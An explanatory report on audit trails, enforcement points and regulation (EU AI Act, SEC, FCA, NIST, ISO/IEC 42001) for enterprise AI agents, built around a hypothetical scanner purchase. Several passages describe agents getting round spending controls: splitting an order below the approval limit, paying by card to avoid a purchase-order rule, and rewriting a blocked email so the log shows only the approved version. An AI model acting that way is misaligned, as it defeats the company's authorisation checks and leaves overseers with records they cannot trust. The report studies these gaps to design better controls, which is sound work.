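# Audit records and enforceable controls for enterprise AI agents

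## AI agents in enterprises and why their ordinary logs fall short

An AI *agent* is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts on other systems through tools. For example, a program that reads a supplier's reply, checks the budget and places the order is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts an email for someone else to send is not. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that make decisions and take action "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". An enterprise agent acts on a company's behalf inside the company's own systems.

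Companies already use AI agents in purchasing. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases. Finance departments worry less that such an agent will invent a number than that it has too much authority, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026). Companies have long split financial work between people, so that whoever sets up a new supplier cannot also approve its invoice and release the payment. An agent with access to email, procurement, accounting software and payment systems can do all three under one login.

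A company that gives such work to an agent has to be able to show afterwards what the agent did and who allowed it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that for most deployed agent systems, nobody can establish with confidence what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. This is a position paper and doesn't base the claim on a survey of companies, but following a single order through the logs makes the claim easy to believe.

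### One order, step by step

At a hypothetical company, the head of purchasing must approve any purchase above EUR 5,000. A warehouse manager wants twelve handheld scanners at EUR 600 each, for a total of EUR 7,200. She types her request into the company's general assistant, an AI agent that passes it to the procurement agent.

The procurement agent contains a language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot access or change any other system by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input (the manager's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools), sends it to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the input for the next round. Booth and colleagues describe much the same loop, in which the agent receives instructions,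 fetches more context based on them, and may call the model several times before it acts or replies.

Each request by an agent to another system is a *tool call*. To order the scanners, the agent makes four tool calls: it searches the catalogue, fetches a quote, checks the warehouse's budget, and creates a purchase order for EUR 7,200. The first three only read data. The fourth changes the purchasing system, the company's authoritative database of orders. Once the supplier accepts the order, the company owes money.

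An agent's *path* is the sequence of actions it has taken so far in a task, here the search, the quote, the budget check and then the order. Paths matter because the procurement agent could also have placed two orders for six scanners, at EUR 3,600 per order. Each order is under the limit, but together they exceed it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists this pattern among seven threats as tool chain abuse, in which each call is permitted on its own but policy forbids the combination.

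The *delegation chain* is the sequence of people and agents through which the acting agent received its authority. Here it runs from the manager to the assistant to the procurement agent. According to Tallam, existing authorisation software typically keeps only the most recent caller in the chain. This discards the information needed to judge whether the manager had any right to order scanners.

### What an auditor would ask

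Six months later, an auditor reviews the order as part of a sample. She wants to know who asked for it, which agent acted, under what authority, which rule applied, who approved it and what changed. The company has a log of its model use, an application log that the harness writes, and the purchasing system's log. These logs typically contain roughly the following.

| Auditor's question | Model-usage log | Application log | Purchasing system's log |
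|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | At most a conversation number | Perhaps a user name, if a developer thought to log it | No, only the agent's account |
| Which agent acted? | The model's name, not the agent's | Usually yes | An account that several agents may share |
| Under what authority? | No | The last caller, rarely the whole chain | The account's permissions |
| Which rule applied? | No | Perhaps a message such as "approval required", without the rule's version | Only if the system has a spending limit of its own |
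| Who approved it? | No | Perhaps a note that approval arrived | Only if the approval took place in this system |
| What changed? | No | The request and a success code | Yes |

The model-usage log is the easiest to judge because it has a public specification. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which is still in development, lists the fields that a trace of one model call should contain. It requires only the operation and the provider in every case, calls for the model's name where available, and recommends token counts (a measure of how much text went in and out) and settings such as temperature. Recording the text itself is opt-in, and the specification warns that the text probably contains sensitive information. The order amount, EUR 7,200, is in the arguments of a tool call, which is part of the model's output. On the default settings, the auditor can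 therefore learn that a model ran and how many tokens it used, but not the order amount.

Turning on text capture helps establish the amount and possibly the manager's original wording, but not the requester, the authority, the rule or the approver, because the specification lists no fields for them. A company can add its own fields, but the log will still omit any detail the company didn't anticipate needing. The specification also names fields that help with sampling, which means choosing which traces to keep. Keeping one trace in a hundred can help explain why a system is slow, but the trace for this particular order would probably be discarded.

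The application log gets closer. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around models, lists what a harness typically logs: every model call, tool call, memory access and decision branch, plus totals such as step counts and error rates. The log would therefore include the purchase order, with the supplier, the amount and a success code, but the approval tends to be missing. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers replayed existing agent runs through a monitor that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so rules that depend on history could only flag risky types of action. For the scanners, such a monitor could flag the purchase but could not check whether anyone had approved it beforehand. Production tracing normally records the time of each call, so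 the missing approvals are the more worrying gap.

Nian and colleagues give the general reason in a short proposition. Write $\pi$ for a rule, $F_\pi$ for the fields that a check of the rule requires, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the log. The check $\pi(\mathcal{L})$ can come out as comply, violate or undecidable, with the symbol $\bot$ for the last. If some field in $F_\pi$ is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, then

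$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

however many events the log contains. The spending rule needs the amount, the approval and the time of each. Leave out the approval, and ten thousand further lines about tokens and latency will not settle whether the company followed its own rule. The authors themselves call this "not a deep result", and it isn't, but it does mean that a company can log a great deal and still have nothing to show the auditor.

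Ordinary logs also omit failed attempts. In an example from the same paper, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it and a human approves the second attempt, but the log shows only the email that was sent. The auditor cannot tell a run with no violations from one in which the agent got around the policy. Similarly, if the procurement agent had first tried to order the full EUR 7,200, been refused and then placed two orders of EUR 3,600, a log of successful orders would show only two small, unremarkable purchases.

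The purchasing system has the best evidence of what changed, with an order number, a supplier, an amount and a time. But its "created by" field contains the procurement agent's service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. The warehouse manager's name isn't in the record. The head of purchasing's name is there if the company routes approvals through the purchasing system, which is a real argument for doing so, but not if he gave his approval in a chat window that the harness reads.

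An auditor can join the three logs easily if they all carry a common identifier for the task, which someone must have arranged in advance. Without one, the auditor has to match timestamps and amounts by hand. Joining the logs also cannot restore an approval that no system recorded. Even with detailed traces, as Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER*, a reviewer who can see every event must still reconstruct which actions and checks matter for a given conclusion.

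### Logs for debugging and trails for evidence

These logs fall short because they were designed for a different reader, not because they are badly made. Tallam describes a log entry as free text or loosely structured data that a developer reads during an incident. Programmers decide where to write entries, and nothing guarantees that the set is complete or unaltered. An audit record is for an auditor, regulator or investigator who wants to establish what the system did and under whose authority, perhaps years later and perhaps with only part of the material. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reaches the same view in the context of banks' model reviews, concluding that observability tools were made for the engineers who run the agents and that independent review needs more.

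Tallam draws four requirements from this. Every audit record must follow the same fixed schema. The architecture must ensure a complete set by producing one record per decision, rather than relying on developers to remember to log each one. Later readers must be able to detect alterations. Readers who have only some of the records must still be able to put limits on what the system might have done. On this view, the common practice of tagging an ordinary log stream "compliance" fails because the tag adds none of these properties.

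*Externalization in LLM Agents* lists compliance auditing among the uses of the records that engineers debug with, and audits and debugging may well draw on the same raw material. But routine maintenance can make those records unreliable as evidence. An engineer might shorten the retention period to save storage, drop a bulky field, or rename another in a new release. Each change is sensible for a debugging log, but any one of them can destroy the evidence about the scanners.

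An auditor needs evidence from two kinds of entry. An *action record* is the structured entry for one proposed or completed agent action, such as the purchase order for EUR 7,200, and exists even if the order never went through. A *governance record* is the entry for a human or organisational decision, such as an approval, override, shutdown, exception or rule change. Examples are the head of purchasing's approval and a later decision to raise the limit to EUR 8,000. The *audit trail* is the linked body of action records and governance records, kept so that an outsider can rely on it. For the scanner purchase, it links the order to the approval and to the limit in force that day. A trail is *tamper-evident* if it is built so that a checker can detect later alteration or deletion, though it may not prevent either. Someone might change 7,200 to 4,800 after the fact, but a check would expose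 the change, usually because a cryptographic fingerprint no longer matches.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit trail as a layer that combines scattered events into one tamper-evident ledger. Those events come from fine-tuning, deploying and monitoring a model, but an agent's trail has to record each tool call. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed, only two offered any tamper evidence or cryptographic protection.

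Governance records, which cover an agent's surroundings rather than its work, are easy to overlook. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that for some weeks in 2025 Microsoft's product for building agents did not log four kinds of change to agents' settings, including changes to logging and authentication, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Microsoft fixed the fault after her report. In later tests, two of the four were again missing from the log at times, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem. A company that relied on the documentation would have had no reason to suspect a gap. For the procurement agent, the equivalent would be someone raising a spending limit on Monday and lowering it on Wednesday, with neither change logged.

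### Why records and controls need each other

Companies using AI agents need to record what happened and to turn general frameworks into controls that act on what the agents do. The second task has its own vocabulary.

A *risk framework* is a law, standard or guideline that specifies which risks to manage but usually not the mechanism for managing them. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, don't specify how the company should handle an order for scanners. From a framework or its own policy, the company takes a *control objective*, a goal such as "spending is authorised". A *control* is a specific mechanism or procedure that serves the objective, here the approval by the head of purchasing. A control can also work after the event, such as a monthly review of large orders. A *runtime control* can allow, deny, delay, alter or escalate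 an action before it takes effect, so it would hold the EUR 7,200 order until the approval arrives. It does so at an *enforcement point*, the place in the software where proposed actions are checked before they take effect, for instance between the harness and the purchasing system. The enforcement point applies a *rule set*, which consists of machine-readable rules such as "if the amount exceeds 5,000, require approval", as distinct from the company's written policy on purchases.

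A rule set can diverge from the policy it is meant to enforce. If the policy covers "purchases" but the rule covers only the tool call that creates purchase orders, an agent that can also pay by company card can bypass the rule. Tallam calls this approval evasion and attributes it to approvals that cover a named action when they should cover the power to spend.

If the company has a control but no record, the enforcement point may hold the order and the head of purchasing may approve it, but an auditor cannot tell this case from one in which the agent bypassed the check. Nian and colleagues find that existing enforcement tools can block an action as it happens but typically do not support checking compliance afterwards. If the company has a record but no control, even a flawless record may prove that the agent ordered EUR 7,200 of scanners without approval only after the scanners are in the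 warehouse and the invoice is due. By then it is too late to stop the order, although the record helps to assign responsibility and perhaps to repair the rule.

Building the two together is also practical. The enforcement point has access to the proposed order, the applicable rule and the outcome at the same moment, so it can write the record as it makes the check. For this reason, Nian and colleagues regard enforcement as one of the main ways to get auditable agents. They also note that software at that point usually captures the immediate caller more reliably than the people and agents further up the chain, so it would log the procurement agent but might well miss the warehouse manager.

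Standards bodies have not settled how to close that last gap. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

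## What laws, regulators and risk frameworks ask for

The laws, supervisory expectations, standards and frameworks that apply to enterprise agents are not equally binding. Authorities can fine a company that breaks a binding law. A supervisory expectation is a regulator's published view of how firms should meet rules they already have to obey, and a firm that ignores it will have to explain why at its next inspection. A certifiable standard binds only companies that adopt it or whose customers insist on it, and an outside body can check whether they meet it. A voluntary framework offers advice that companies can choose whether to follow.

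A text's legal force is a poor guide to its relevance to a particular agent. The EU AI Act is the best-known binding text, but its logging and oversight duties almost certainly don't apply to an agent that buys warehouse scanners. Accounting laws often apply to such an agent, even though they don't mention AI.

### When an agent counts as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides duties between the *provider*, who develops an AI system (or has someone develop it) and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses the system in its work. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act covers providers that place a system on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere. A company that builds and uses its own procurement agent is both provider and deployer.

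The duties on logs and human oversight apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it has a use listed in Annex III. For most companies, the relevant Annex III uses are in employment: screening job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring performance. Annex III also covers assessing the creditworthiness of individuals and pricing life and health insurance. Neither the system's autonomy nor the amount of money at stake is a criterion.

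Ordering twelve scanners for EUR 7,200 is not on the list, and a larger order wouldn't be either. But a small change in the job can put an agent on it. If the warehouse manager asks for ten temporary workers instead, and the procurement agent ranks the applicants that an agency sends, the agent is doing recruitment, which is on the list. A credit check on a supplier who trades as an individual is arguably on the list too, since the entry refers to natural persons.

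Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts incoming CVs by date might qualify, but a system that profiles people never does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, still requires a provider that relies on the exemption to document its assessment before launch, and national authorities can ask to see it.

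A company that repurposes a general-purpose agent for a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting system and takes on a provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. The amended Article 25 releases the vendor from this obligation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors have an obvious reason to include such a clause in their terms, so a company planning to use a bought agent in hiring should check for one first.

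The Omnibus also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but this matters little to companies using agents. The term appears in a new annex of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine.

### What the Act requires for logs and oversight

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is a design requirement that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article sets no further requirements for nearly all high-risk systems.

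Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is the exception. Logs of those systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and which people verified the result. The drafters could list these fields when they had one definite use in mind. A hiring agent has no such list, so its provider has to work out whether the agent's delegation chain, the version of the rule it ran under and the name of the approver are "relevant" events.

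Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs. Providers must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to the text of Article 19 published online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the record of tool calls while the deployer holds the approvals, and each has to keep only the logs it controls.

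The six-month minimum is short. The auditor who picked the scanner order for her sample arrived six months after the purchase, and a company that kept its logs for exactly the minimum would be deleting them that week. The Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which may well be longer, but it doesn't specify how much longer.

Article 14 also begins with a design duty, which is to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page. Under the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, a law firm, those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar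 that leaves it in a safe state.

None of this amounts to approval before an action. A stop button wouldn't have prevented the EUR 7,200 order, because a tool call takes about a second and nobody would have had a reason to press the button until the call had finished. The power to reverse an output is also less useful for an agent than for a system that only recommends, since a company cannot always reverse a contract. The nearest thing in the Act to a runtime control is in its preamble, which says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). A spending limit at an enforcement point outside the language model fits that description well. However, recitals only guide how courts read the articles and create no duties of their own.

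Article 26 puts the matching duties on deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system according to its instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It lists as evidence a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. This list is commentary and does not appear in the Act, but it comes close to describing a governance record.

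### The dates after the Digital Omnibus, and the missing standards

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, dated 8 July, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and replaced it with two later ones:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use in Annex III, which covers most enterprise agents that are high-risk at all
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through the product laws in Annex I

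The wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 is unchanged. Material written before July 2026 often gives the old date, and compliance calendars may still show it.

As a further concession, if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only once its design changes significantly. According to a recital, the date that counts is the launch of the first unit of a given type and model. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 and not significantly redesigned afterwards could therefore stay outside the rules, although agents for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors replace the language models inside their agents several times a year, so a company that wants to rely on the concession will have to argue that each replacement was not a significant change.

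The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Standards matter because authorities presume that a system meets a legal requirement if it conforms to the corresponding *harmonised standard*, one written at the Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for providers, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

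ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, went to national bodies for a vote as a draft in 2025, and the European standards bodies plan to adopt it. They are also drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Until one of these becomes a harmonised standard, no log format is presumed to satisfy Article 12. Until then, the *Records guide* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the Omnibus. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including 12 and 14, and Articles 25 and 26.

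In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. She is right about the articles on logs and oversight, which did not change. She also complains that the high-risk rules demand too much, but for logging the problem is that nobody can yet tell how much they require.

### Financial record-keeping as a sector example

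Finance has had rules on authorising and recording transactions for much longer, and some of them apply to the scanners. Since 1977, US law has required companies with registered securities to keep accounts that reflect their transactions "in reasonable detail". They must also maintain internal controls that give reasonable assurance that "transactions are executed in accordance with management's general or specific authorization". Under the procurement rule, management gives general authorisation for orders up to EUR 5,000 and requires specific authorisation above that. The statute has no exception for orders that software places.

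Accounting law also tends to set longer retention periods than the AI Act. German companies, for instance, must keep invoices and other accounting vouchers for eight years, while the AI Act's minimum is six months. The German rule covers the invoice for the scanners, but not necessarily the agent's tool calls or the chat message in which the head of purchasing gave approval.

Securities firms face much more exact rules. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep trade ledgers for six years and most business communications for three. Brokers must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase or, since a 2022 amendment, in a system that logs every modification and deletion with the time and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible. A reader can rely on the original content under either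 option, so the rule is one of the few binding texts that come close to requiring tamper evidence.

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) requires investment firms to keep data on all orders and transactions for five years. Their transaction reports to the authorities must identify the people or computer algorithms responsible for the investment decision and its execution. Trading firms must therefore already report which agent acted, one of the auditor's questions in the scanner case. Legislators could be this exact because a trade is a standard event with a price, a quantity, a buyer and a seller. An enterprise agent's tool calls have no such common form. One call might create a purchase order, another might change a supplier's bank details, and another might send an email.

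Under Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act, financial institutions keep the logs of high-risk systems as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

### What the UK's financial regulator expects

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen not to write rules specific to AI. *AI Regulation in Financial Services*, a December 2025 overview by the law firm BCLP, describes the FCA's approach as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. The FCA relies on existing regimes, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the business.

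Firms welcomed this but found it hard to apply, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices drawn from its supervision and its testing programmes, and updated it on 1 December. The paper covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the FCA paper found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to produce evidence, because it expects closer scrutiny from supervisors.

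The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November, addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they built the agent or bought it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks need "in real time and in stress situations". Of the regulators' texts discussed here, the FCA's comes closest to asking for runtime controls.

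The guidance also covers customers' agents that approach the firm. The firm should work out how it will recognise an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability it takes on if it does. The FCA has consumers' personal agents in mind, but a bank could sensibly ask the same questions about the procurement agent. The company would then need to prove the delegation chain to the bank on the day of the payment, well before any audit.

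These are expectations about how firms meet existing duties, so breaching the guidance is not an offence in itself. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) still identifies an enforcement risk where firms cannot produce evidence of testing, validation or oversight of models they buy in, particularly where a contract prevents a meaningful audit or the firm takes the vendor's word. According to the law firm, the FCA does not regard lack of access to explanations or controls as a defence. A firm that lets a vendor keep the agent's logs should therefore secure access to them in the contract.

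### A certifiable standard: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections an organisation uses to manage AI. Organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI can choose to adopt it, and an accredited body can then certify them.

The standard's Annex A lists 38 controls. One requires the organisation to decide at which stages of an AI system's life to keep event logs, which must at least cover the time when the system is in use. Other controls cover responsibilities, monitoring in operation and processes for responsible use. The organisation must record which controls it applies in a statement of applicability and justify any it leaves out. The standard also requires the organisation to choose its own retention period and log fields, document these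 choices and check that it follows them.

A certified company using the procurement agent would presumably have a documented decision to log purchases, someone responsible for the log and an internal audit of both. It might still log only successful orders, if that is what it had decided to log.

### Voluntary frameworks and NIST's unfinished work on agents

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, organises AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and builds a culture of managing risk. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and monitors those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them, including how to respond to failures. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each a sentence describing an outcome.

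Two of the framework's subcategories show its level of detail. Map 3.5 calls for "processes for human oversight" to be "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the organisation's policies. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. The EUR 5,000 limit would satisfy Map 3.5, but so would a EUR 50,000 limit or a weekly meeting, because the framework doesn't specify which control a company should choose.

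In July 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework, with suggested actions for many of the framework's subcategories. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which concerns spending limits or audit records.

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It promotes industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The paper by Booth and colleagues on tying agents' actions to human authorisation is part of the same effort. The initiative itself sets no requirements.

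A separate NIST project should provide more concrete material than the AI framework. It builds on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt by choice. AU-3, the catalogue's control on audit records, requires each record to include the event's type, time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of the people or systems involved. An *overlay* selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. An overlay for agents could specify, for example, whether "identity" in AU-3 means only the procurement agent's service account or also the warehouse manager who made the request.

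NIST has not published that overlay. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the proposed use cases. The project has released a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST put out for discussion in January 2026. In October, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, without changing which systems it covers, because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

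Outside the United States, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international document on AI safety, includes a principle of auditability. It is not binding either.

### What the texts share and what they leave open

All of these texts leave responsibility with people and organisations. Most also call for some kind of record, and the ones about AI call for a human to be able to step in. They differ most in how specifically they describe the record.

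| Text | Does it bind the company buying scanners? | How long to keep records | What a record must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Not for this use | At least six months | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; a list of fields only for remote biometric identification |
| US law on accounts and internal controls | If it has securities registered in the US | Set by other rules | Transactions "in reasonable detail" |
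| SEC Rule 17a-4 | No, only brokers | Three or six years for most records | Every change to a record, if the broker chooses that form of storage |
| MiFIR | No, only investment firms | Five years | Order and trade data; transaction reports identify the person or algorithm responsible |
| FCA papers of 2026 | No, they address the financial sector | Left to existing rules | No set fields; evidence of understanding and control |
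| ISO/IEC 42001 | By choice or by contract | The company decides | The company decides |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | By choice | Not specified | Not specified |
| NIST SP 800-53 | By choice, outside US federal agencies | The organisation decides | Event type, time, place, source, outcome and identities |

None of the laws or frameworks in the table requires audit records to include the full delegation chain or the version of the rule that the enforcement point applied. None sets an amount above which a human must approve a purchase, which is unsurprising because the right amount varies by business.

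There is a good argument for leaving the mechanism unspecified. The American provision on authorised transactions was written when companies kept paper ledgers, and it applies to AI agents without amendment because Congress specified the goal and not the mechanism. The biometric list in Article 12, by contrast, suits a system that searches a database for a face but would be useless for one that places orders. If the drafters had written a general list of fields with the chatbots of 2023 in mind, they would probably have required the user's text and the model's reply, and companies would now be storing both for every agent while lawfully omitting the approval.

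Firms complain that they can't tell what is enough. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that even the FCA's October paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects. The guidance on agents appeared six days later, but it too describes what firms should understand and leaves them to work out how to prove it. The industry disagrees on the remedy. In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the trade body TheCityUK's submission to the regulator, some members wanted illustrative, non-binding scenarios, while others wanted any further clarification to rest on clearly defined problems backed by evidence, presumably because examples tend to become rules.

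A statute can leave mechanisms open when standards, overlays or decided cases supply the detail, but for agents that detail is mostly missing. The complaint about open rules is therefore stronger than their defenders allow. The EU acknowledged the gap when it postponed its own rules for lack of standards, and NIST's overlays for agents are still proposals. Meanwhile, companies bear the risk, and one that logs too little may find out only when it is investigated.

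## Turning a framework requirement into a control

Suppose a programmer has to write a check that applies Map 3.5, the NIST framework's subcategory on human oversight, to the scanner order. The procurement agent proposes a tool call that would create a purchase order for EUR 7,200, and the enforcement point must allow, refuse or hold it. To write the check, the programmer needs to know which tool calls the requirement covers, when it applies and what the enforcement point should do when it does. Map 3.5 doesn't specify any of this, so someone at the company must decide it.

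### Why frameworks don't compile into rules

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework cannot be compiled, meaning converted mechanically into instructions that a computer can carry out. They set goals for an organisation and assign responsibilities within it, but they define no policy language, no set of agent actions and no model of how an agent runs. A company can therefore satisfy a framework while its agent operates without any meaningful runtime control.

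The main obstacle is missing information, which better translation cannot supply. If the company asked a language model to turn Map 3.5 into a rule, the model would have to invent the spending limit and the approver.

Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards and concedes that his claims about what they omit are not formal proofs. But *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) used the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 and still found that the teams deploying an agent must select and connect the technical capabilities themselves, so the gap is probably real.

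Some duties would be hard to turn into rules even if the company supplied every missing detail. Whether a decision is fair or proportionate depends on context, and a fixed rule can capture only part of it. Other problems are better fixed without a rule. If the procurement agent can log in to the payroll system, taking away the login is simpler and safer than writing a runtime rule that anticipates everything the agent might do there.

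### Koch's five steps

Koch offers his method as a lightweight tool for design reviews, in which a team examines a system before building or releasing it. The steps are to extract the objective, write it as a structured control, score how well software could enforce it at runtime, assign it to a layer, and name the evidence and the owner.

**Extracting the objective.** The team starts from a sentence in a framework or company policy and states the goal behind it. For the scanners, the goal is that spending is authorised. As a precaution, Cuneo and colleagues also record whether each obligation comes from law, regulation, contract, professional duty, company policy or a strategic commitment. The EUR 5,000 limit is company policy, so management can raise it. However, if the company has securities registered in the United States, it cannot waive the accounting law that requires management to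 authorise transactions.

**Writing the control tuple.** A tuple is an ordered list of fields. Koch's has seven:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \varphi, \delta, \varepsilon, o \rangle$$

He fills it in for a rule about approved vendors. The spending rule fits the same form:

| Field | Meaning | The EUR 5,000 rule |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | The acting principal: a human, an agent or a sub-agent | The procurement agent, acting for the warehouse manager |
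| $x$ | The class of action | Creating a purchase order or increasing an existing one |
| $r$ | The protected resource or external effect | The company's money, which an accepted order commits |
| $\varphi$ | The precondition or relevant context | The order would take the task's total above EUR 5,000 |
| $\delta$ | The control decision | Escalate to the head of purchasing, then allow or deny |
| $\varepsilon$ | The evidence the control must produce | A record of the order, the rule's version, the requester, the approver, the answer and the times |
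| $o$ | The accountable owner | The finance director |

The decision field can take five values in Koch's scheme: allow, deny, escalate, log only and rewrite. The spending rule uses three of them. Let $m$ be the total that the agent would have committed in this task once the order went through. Then

$$
\delta =
\begin{cases}
\text{allow} & \text{if } m \le 5000 \text{, or the head of purchasing has approved the order} \\
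\text{escalate} & \text{if } m > 5000 \text{ and he has not yet answered} \\
\text{deny} & \text{if } m > 5000 \text{ and he has refused}
\end{cases}
$$

Writing the rule this way forces the company to decide things its policy may have left vague. An order for exactly EUR 5,000 goes through, but the second of two EUR 3,600 orders in one task doesn't, because it brings $m$ to 7,200. The finance director owns the rule here so that the head of purchasing, who grants the approvals, cannot also change the limit on his own. Another company might reasonably choose a different owner, but it would have to put a name in the field.

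The tuple has no fields for where in the system the control acts or what happens if it fails, both of which Cuneo and colleagues require for each control. If the approval software is down, the enforcement point could hold every large order or let them all through. In the paper's fictional example, a bank's payment assistant cannot make new payments while a required control or the record of actions is unavailable. Holding large orders would also suit the procurement agent, since waiting an afternoon for scanners does less harm than leaving the limit unenforced.

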